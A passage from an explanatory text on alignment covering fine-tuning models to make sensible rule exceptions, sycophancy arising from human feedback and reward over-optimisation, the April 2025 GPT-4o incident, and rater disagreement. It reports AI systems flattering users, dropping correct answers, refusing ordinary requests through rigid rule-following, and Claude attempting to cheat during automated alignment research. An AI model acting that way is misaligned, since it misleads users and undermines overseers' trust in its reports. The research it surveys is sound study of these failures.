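The simplest intervention was to tell the model to reason within one of three ethical frameworks. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, deontology by duties, and virtue ethics by character. This instruction changed the model's justification much more than its decision. Told to reason as a consequentialist, GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour because the friend might be upset about the budget, but its justification left out how the friend would feel about having no cake. Under virtue ethics, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout still differed significantly from people in every case the researchers could compare, GPT-4o in all but two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all but eight.

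Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. The researchers measured the average distance between a model's refusal rate and people's. If 40% of people refuse and a model always does, for instance, the distance is 60 percentage points. Asking GPT-4o-mini to work through the policy and the exception before answering reduced its average distance from 45.3 points to 40.6. (Zero isn't a realistic target. With only about 50 people per case, chance alone would leave even a perfect model roughly five points away.)

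### Training on answers and on explanations

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a separate model for each scenario, either on people's yes-or-no answers alone or on the answers followed by their explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not any Claude or Llama model.

| Training | GPT-4o: distance from people, in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash: distance from people, in points |
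|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations clearly helped GPT-4o, but Gemini did slightly better without them. The paper's abstract calls explanations "critical for alignment", which is true of GPT-4o at most.

Even the two GPT-4o results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies, so the result for yes-or-no answers covers four scenarios and the result for explanations covers five. The training sets also differed in size, with all 303 responses per scenario for yes-or-no answers and only 50 for explanations. The gain from explanations is more impressive because it was larger despite using about a sixth of the examples.

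It is unclear why labels were enough for Gemini. The base model was already more flexible, so it may have needed less correction. Labels can also contain information that explanations leave out. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues that the most important judgements are often the hardest to put into words, and that fine-tuning lets a model learn to make them without a written explanation.

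The second and third rows of the table provide little evidence about generalisation, because the researchers tested each model on the same six cases it had trained on, against the answers of the same participants. A model could do well on those tests by memorising how often people said yes. Only the last row involves new situations, because the researchers trained each model on one scenario, such as the flour, and tested it on the other nine.

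GPT-4o's average distance of 23.6 points is a little over half that of the untrained model. That is a substantial improvement from 50 examples about a single rule, but it is still far from human judgement. Gemini's 15.8 points is, oddly, better than its result on the scenarios it had trained on, possibly because pooling the refusal rates of several models lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The results include no transfer figure for models trained on labels alone, so they don't show that the explanations made the training transfer.

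### What a reason can rule out

Suppose a participant accepts the return of a shirt that arrived slightly torn. At least three concepts fit that answer, and they differ elsewhere:

| What the model might learn | Arrived slightly torn | Arrived ripped in half | Customer tore it slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy's wording | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The company pays for damage before delivery | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
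| Overlook slight damage | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Accept every return | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The label "yes" rules out only the first row. A label for the shirt that arrived in two pieces could rule out "overlook slight damage". But in all six versions of this scenario, the shirt was already in the described condition when the customer received it, so no number of correct "yes" labels could separate "the company pays" from "accept every return". One participant's explanation, "The shirt was damaged in shipping, business is liable", does separate them. It bases the decision on who caused the damage, and so implies a refusal when the customer did, although nobody asked about that case.

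As with the robot that learned to pick the larger cube, a reason can do this only if training connects its words to the right feature. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with agents in a simulated room. In training, the object that earned the reward was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict a sentence that explained the result by one feature, such as shape, and they chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time. The reward was identical in both conditions, so the difference came from the explanations.

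However, the combinations of colours, shapes and textures changed between episodes, which let the agents learn what the words referred to. A language model has already learned what "damaged in shipping" means, so it may need less of this variation.

Real explanations are also messier than these generated ones. People refused most often when the shirt arrived ripped in half, which doesn't fit the principle that the company pays for damage it caused. They may have doubted the customer's story, or the differences between levels may be partly due to chance.

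### Whether the models learned the reasons

A model that had only become more lenient would also end up closer to people, since the untrained models refused almost everything. To check for this, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six severity levels into all 720 possible orders, so that a model's refusal rate at one level was compared with people's rate at another. A model that granted exceptions at a uniform rate would have matched people about equally well in any order. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the correct order gave the closest match, so the models had not just learned to refuse less.

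This doesn't show that the models learned people's reasons. In six of the ten scenarios, the severity is a number: a price, a distance, an income, a time, a test score or a credit score. A model that had learned "allow it if the number is close to the limit" would pass the check in those scenarios even if it had learned nothing about the limit's purpose. That would still be a proxy for people's reasons, though a better one than the letter of the rule.

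Every case in the study also breaks the rule's wording. None resembles the barefoot visitor with filthy feet, who obeys the wording but defeats the purpose. Adding cases like that would be a simple way to tell whether a model follows the purpose or has learned to make allowances, because only a model that follows the purpose should sometimes be stricter than the wording.

The order of the training text raises another doubt, because each example gave "Yes" or "No" before the explanation. The trained models therefore give a decision before writing any reason, so the explanation can affect the decision only through what training changed inside the models. After training, the models' explanations became almost indistinguishable from people's on a measure of textual similarity. This shows that the models learned to write such explanations, but not that the explanations describe how the models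 decide.

Longer training text can help for reasons unrelated to its content. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to rate conversations, using scores and explanations written by other models. Adding explanations improved the ratings in all 18 tests. But some random strings of words drawn from similar vocabulary helped too, apparently because they stopped the model from fitting the scores too closely. DiSorbo and colleagues ran no equivalent control, though they could have attached each explanation to a different scenario's answers. If GPT-4o had improved as much with these mismatched explanations, the content of the reasons could not have caused the improvement.

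The evidence against relying on small sets of labels is stronger. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on people's judgements of whether they had received a fair share of a pirate treasure. The models moved towards the most common answer and failed to reproduce the range of human judgements. Han and colleagues call this imitation rather than alignment, and suspect that the available datasets are too small. A model that learns only the majority answer can't detect cases on which people split 60 to 40, and how to treat those cases is a separate problem.

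### How far the result has held up elsewhere

*From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) is the closest study to a replication, but it tests prompts rather than fine-tuning. Khan gave GPT-4o 20 new scenarios in which a rule conflicts with common sense. The model gave the expected answer in 80% of them with no special prompt and in 75% with step-by-step reasoning. It reached 95% with a prompt that told it to identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the consequences of following and breaking it.

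GPT-4o made the characteristic mistake in Khan's scenarios when it refused to buy a $1,501.50 laptop on a $1,500 budget. But it got 80% right before any intervention, which makes it much less rigid than the model DiSorbo and colleagues describe. The 75% and 80% scores differ by a single scenario, which is too little to show that step-by-step reasoning does harm. Khan wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the 95% score measures agreement with one researcher's idea of common sense, not with a sample of people.

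Some of the original rigidity may come from prompts that contain only one rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models judge a rule more leniently when it is part of a full set of rules than when it appears alone. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of rules, almost always towards leniency. An agent at work usually has many instructions at once, so it might grant more exceptions than the shirt and flour tests suggest, including some that nobody wants.

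### Whether an agent that makes exceptions is safer

The scenarios stipulate that the shirt was torn on arrival and that a doctor's note confirms the university applicant was ill on the day of the test. But real customers can lie, and a model that has learned to accept sympathetic explanations may be easier to deceive. DiSorbo and colleagues tested only single decisions, and acknowledge that models can behave differently in a longer conversation, where a user has time to manipulate them.

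Their measure also gives equal weight to granting an exception that people would refuse and refusing one that people would find reasonable. That seems fair for a shirt, but with an irreversible payment or a safety rule, wrongly granting an exception could do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict adherence may be preferable where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people.

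People who apply a rule don't always have the authority to waive it. The friend who set the $10 limit can be expected to forgive a cent, but a welfare counsellor didn't set the income threshold for food stamps. Even so, 79.1% of participants would immediately help a family one dollar above it. That may be humane, but an agent trained on such answers would learn to override limits that its operator has no authority to change. Professionals might also follow policy more closely than these participants did.

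In Khan's one remaining failure, a user asked a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The expected answer was yes, but the model classified the rule as a hard constraint and refused. Khan considers the refusal more desirable, in effect conceding that the expected answer was not the safer one.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after small open models correctly granted an exception, they became more likely to allow a similar request that was still forbidden. An agent could avoid some of these risks by asking whoever set the rule. The friend could settle the question of the extra cent with a short message, but participants and models had to answer yes or no.

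## Chat assistants that learn to please instead of to inform

The people who judged the torn shirt had nothing to gain from either decision, but someone who rates a chat assistant's answer often asked the question themselves, and may like the answer partly because it is flattering. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and doesn't include agreeing with a user who is right.

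Agreement can therefore become a proxy for accuracy. Answering accurately and agreeing with the user lead to the same response when the user's claim is true, and differ only when the user is wrong. Unlike the CoinRun training levels, real conversations contain plenty of cases where the two differ, because users are often mistaken. Whether feedback corrects the proxy depends mostly on how people judge the responses in those cases.

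*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that assistants trained on human feedback learn to please. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem, argument or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it. One correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants also discussed it under that poet's name, even though they could identify the real author when asked.

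### What raters reward

To find out whether the feedback itself favoured agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid online workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

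where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The raters evidently wanted accuracy and slightly favoured answers that agreed with the user.

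This analysis doesn't separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

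| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. When the answers differed, the preferred one was more agreeable in about 59% of pairs from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% of pairs from Community Alignment.

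The last column matters most because it contains distinguishing cases. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. This may be because Chatbot Arena collects votes from people on answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people with a misconception tend to think the answer that agrees with them is true. The table fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

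Feedback can teach the wrong concept even when every rater is right. Suppose that in each pair of answers, one agrees with the user's claim and the other disputes it, and raters always choose the accurate one. If 90% of the claims are true, a reward model that scores only agreement with the user will predict 90% of the raters' choices.

### Length and tone in reward models

A reward model can also learn to use length or confidence as a proxy for quality. Longer answers often contain more of what the user needed, and a confident answer may come from a model that has the facts right.

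One of Sharma and colleagues' results shows how hard it is to separate such features from agreement. They used the reward model that had trained Claude 2 to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. But the plain correction gave no details, while the sycophantic reply was the one that a similar reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually won. The sycophantic reply did best on the hardest misconceptions, where it won 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for fuller, better-written replies.

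*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how style affected the scores of an open reward model with 435 million parameters, also trained on hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for two "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which the designers hadn't meant to reward. The study then estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

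| Feature | Points before training on hh-rlhf | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

So the human comparisons reduced the reward model's bonus for eloquence, but more than half of it remained. These are correlations, however, and the bonus could be for some other quality that tends to accompany eloquence and that GPT-4 Turbo didn't label.

As a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human raters on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. Of the features they examined, only positive tone had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. This is a small effect in one small reward model,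 but a language model trained on its scores can adopt a more positive tone in every answer, which could raise its score each time.

The reward model misranked 26% of pairs before any rewriting, but these errors are harder to interpret. Many may be close calls, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the dataset's pairs.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

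If raters prefer an agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score 0.24 points higher. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.24/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When $\tau$ is 0.1, this factor is about 11. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would then agree 74% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time would agree about 10% of the time.

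Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a false claim, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. Ideal training on the reward $r$ changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can decide the result.

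For example, suppose that every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0, but 1% are unusually persuasive and score 5. The average agreeing answer scores only 0.05, so the reward model appears to favour corrections. Here is what happens as optimisation gets stronger:

| Optimisation | Average reward score | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 20% |
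| Weak ($\tau = 2$) | 0.93 | 14% |
| Moderate ($\tau = 1$) | 1.37 | 19% |
| Strong ($\tau = 0.5$) | 4.51 | 88% |

This is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Weak optimisation makes this model more accurate, so a developer who tested it only at that stage would conclude that the reward model works. The spinning robot arm was a similar case.

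Reward models get many distinguishing cases right. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then used best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

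Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. Best-of-$N$ selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, but biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model did worst on difficult questions. Given 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, it still selected a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have selected a sycophantic one for about 25%, presumably because some sets of replies contained no real correction.

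### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

Preference training may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after every stage of training. They used three benchmarks to measure how often the models abandoned a correct answer, echoed a user's opinions, or flattered a user who asked for advice.

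Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase since the imitation stage followed preference training, when developers trained one model, OLMo 3, with rewards that a program can verify. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

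The study doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Example answers can come from existing models, and if those models were trained on human preferences, the examples could pass on what earlier raters liked. It is also unclear whether much larger models behave the same way.

The results show that preference training corrected very little, reducing sycophancy by less than six points in the comparison where it helped most. Sharma and colleagues had noticed something similar in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They argue that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it.

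### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday and that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

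OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

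This explanation is plausible. A signal that slightly favours agreement does no harm as long as another signal penalises false agreement more strongly, but changing their relative weights can make the first outweigh the second. Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and hadn't explicitly asked the testers to look for it. It released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong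 decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the thumbs ratings had just become part of the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. The held-out comparisons in the robot experiments had the same weakness. The expert testers instead used OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

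Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes measurements. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer users an optional early trial, and base its feedback more on long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps only if users eventually discover that the advice was bad.

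### Effects on users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic model considered themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute. The effects did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between replies that participants thought were written by a human and those they thought were written by an AI.

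Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for any fix that relies on asking users which answer they prefer, since many would choose the one that had distorted their judgement.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also compared sycophantic advice with advice that challenged the user, so some of the difference may come from the challenging advice making people more willing to apologise.

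The same study measured how common such advice is. It used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models from several developers endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of actions that involved deception, illegality or other harms. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on requests for advice and found that they offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, far more often than people did.

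Newer models may be less sycophantic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 for sycophancy and its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. But Anthropic was auditing its own models, and the scores don't convert in any obvious way into a rate of bad advice.

The setting also affects how sycophantic a model is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a difference between chat applications and the programming interfaces that researchers often use for tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation also increased it, even when the conversation came from a different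 person, while a long neutral text slightly reduced it. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. A model that passes a sycophancy test without this context could therefore still be sycophantic with a regular user.

### Repairs that use better human feedback

Balancing the comparisons can weaken the link between agreement and reward. If half of the users' claims in the earlier example were true instead of 90%, a reward model that scored only agreement would predict half of the choices correctly, no better than guessing, and would have to learn something else to improve. The dataset needs both true and false claims, because if users were always wrong, it would reward contradicting them.

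Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting preference data along these lines, but they haven't tested whether this reduces sycophancy. This would work only if raters judge the added cases correctly. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, so giving their votes on those claims more weight would make the reward model worse. Recruiting different raters, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend, would help more with data like these.

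**Correcting for length** follows a similar logic. A developer can train a reward model with a separate term for length,

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer and $q$ is meant to capture everything else, then use only $q$ as the reward. As with the coin and the wall, this requires comparisons in which length and quality differ. Without them, subtracting $\alpha\,\ell(y)$ may penalise useful detail. Revel and colleagues suggest labelling datasets so that developers can balance style features against the values they want to teach, but they haven't trained a reward model on such data.

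Collecting raters' reasons for their choices could also help, as it did when Hwang and colleagues taught simulated robots to pick the larger cube. If a rater prefers a chat answer that is both more accurate and longer, adding "because it is correct" could make clear that the choice was based on accuracy rather than length. However, a rater who shares the user's misconception would sincerely give the same reason for choosing the wrong answer.

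### Repairs that replace human verdicts

Sharma and colleagues found an improvement that required no new feedback. They added a request for truthfulness to the conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored an answer, and best-of-$N$ selection then produced less sycophantic answers. The reward model must therefore have been able to detect truthfulness better than its ordinary scores suggested, much as the maze-running mouse's network tracked the cheese. Even with the request, the reward model did much worse than a judge that always preferred the truth.

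Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ \tau \log(m_1/m_0)\}.$$

In the strongest case in the over-optimisation example, this penalty is 1.7 points, and it would reduce agreement from 88% to the original 20%. But it applies equally to every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which agreeing answers training favours. Almost all the agreeing answers that remained would be persuasive ones, which originally made up only 1% of agreeing answers. The penalty also doesn't remove the sycophancy a model had before preference training, which accounted for nearly all the sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

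The proposal is only theoretical, but Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Any such method needs software that reliably detects both false claims and agreement with them. If the software misses subtle agreement, training can favour answers that subtly agree with false claims.

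Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

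Anthropic reported a more automated approach in August 2026. It had Claude research ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed training data and methods, trained a model and tested it on public benchmarks. For sycophancy, 98% of its proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations as it writes, to get cleaner examples than prompting alone would produce.

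Across the ten failures, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best ones also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used. These results are encouraging, particularly because the approach changes the example answers, which may be where much of the sycophancy comes from. People no longer choose between answers, but their judgement still shapes the benchmarks, which determine what counts as sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* found that some forms of social sycophancy are hard to reduce by fine-tuning, so success on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

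Claude also sometimes tried to cheat. Another Claude model found attempts in 39 of the roughly 1,600 research records it reviewed. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged a fixed set of capabilities, but acknowledges that the methods it kept may have damaged others. It didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OLMo 3 agreed with its users more after that kind of training.

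## Raters who disagree with each other and with themselves

The repairs for sycophancy assume that somebody can identify the better answer, but raters often disagree about which one is better, and sometimes they contradict themselves. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 choose A. The split could be random error, if A is better by everyone's standards but the task is tedious and each person picks the wrong answer 40% of the time. It could be real disagreement, if 60 people want a short answer and 40 want a long one. Or it could be a shared bias, if B is better by everyone's standards but 60 people choose A because it is more fluently written.

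A reward model fitted to these choices gives A the same lead, 0.41 points, in every case. The causes differ in what happens next:

| Cause of the 60–40 split | If the same people judge again | What a large majority vote selects |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | About 52% repeat their choice | The better answer |
| Real disagreement | Nearly all repeat it | What the larger group wants |
| Shared bias | Most repeat it | The worse answer |

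Asking people twice can expose random error, but it can't tell real disagreement from a shared bias.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and other published figures are similar or lower. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house experts with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs, counting ties. They chose opposite answers on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

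Individual raters clash more often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. (The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so most of its users would never have seen them.) The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes, of which a pair could have several. Each of these causes applied to at least 14% of the sampled pairs in one or both datasets:

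| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

One user, for example, asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This seems right for many of these pairs. But the researchers judged the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately, and a rater with a plausible reason for a choice might still choose differently a week later.

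*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want models to use remembered information about a user, tested how consistently people judge the same answers. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 59% when their first preference was slight. If each person had a settled preference and erred independently, 68% would mean an error rate of 20% per answer, compared with about 16% for InstructGPT's raters. The tasks differ and ten people is a very small sample, but people may disagree with themselves about as much as they disagree with each other.

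Some answers may not express a preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from decades of survey research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random replies, apparently because they had no opinion and wanted to be cooperative. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the wording affects it. For example, describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

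In two datasets, raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The new majority isn't necessarily better, because the consistent raters may also hold different views from those removed.

### Who disagrees about what

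One of the datasets they used, PRISM, was designed to study disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to have live conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

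Before the conversations, participants also rated how important various qualities are in a model, from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less on how important it is for a model to reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

People from different groups raised somewhat different subjects. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and participants in the United States asked about abortion more than those in any other region. But only 11% of the relationships the researchers tested were statistically significant, and people from different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and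 seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked nearly identical questions still differed in which answers they liked.

The models' ranking depended on the rater and the topic. Palm-2 dropped four places among US participants, Llama-7b dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. No model was the favourite of a majority. Even the model that US participants chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three random others.

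These models date from 2023, so the rankings no longer matter much. PRISM exaggerates how much people disagree in everyday use, because the researchers steered two thirds of the conversations towards values or controversy. But it may also understate disagreement, because the participants were all English-speaking online workers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### What more raters can fix

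Random error makes feedback less efficient. In the earlier odds calculation, the system starts with odds of 1:9 for the intended concept. If a rater is right 60% of the time, each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 1.5. Reaching at least 9:1 requires a factor of 81, which takes 11 more correct answers than wrong ones. That lead grows by 0.2 per answer on average, so this takes about 55 answers.

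| Raters are right | Lead needed | Answers needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2 | 2.5 |
| 84% | 3 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 11 | 55 |
| 55% | 22 | 220 |

A developer could collect 55 answers on one distinguishing case, and perhaps 220. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the developer knows how frequent they are. Errors can do more harm in real training than the calculation suggests. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, larger sets of noisy comparisons sometimes made the results worse.

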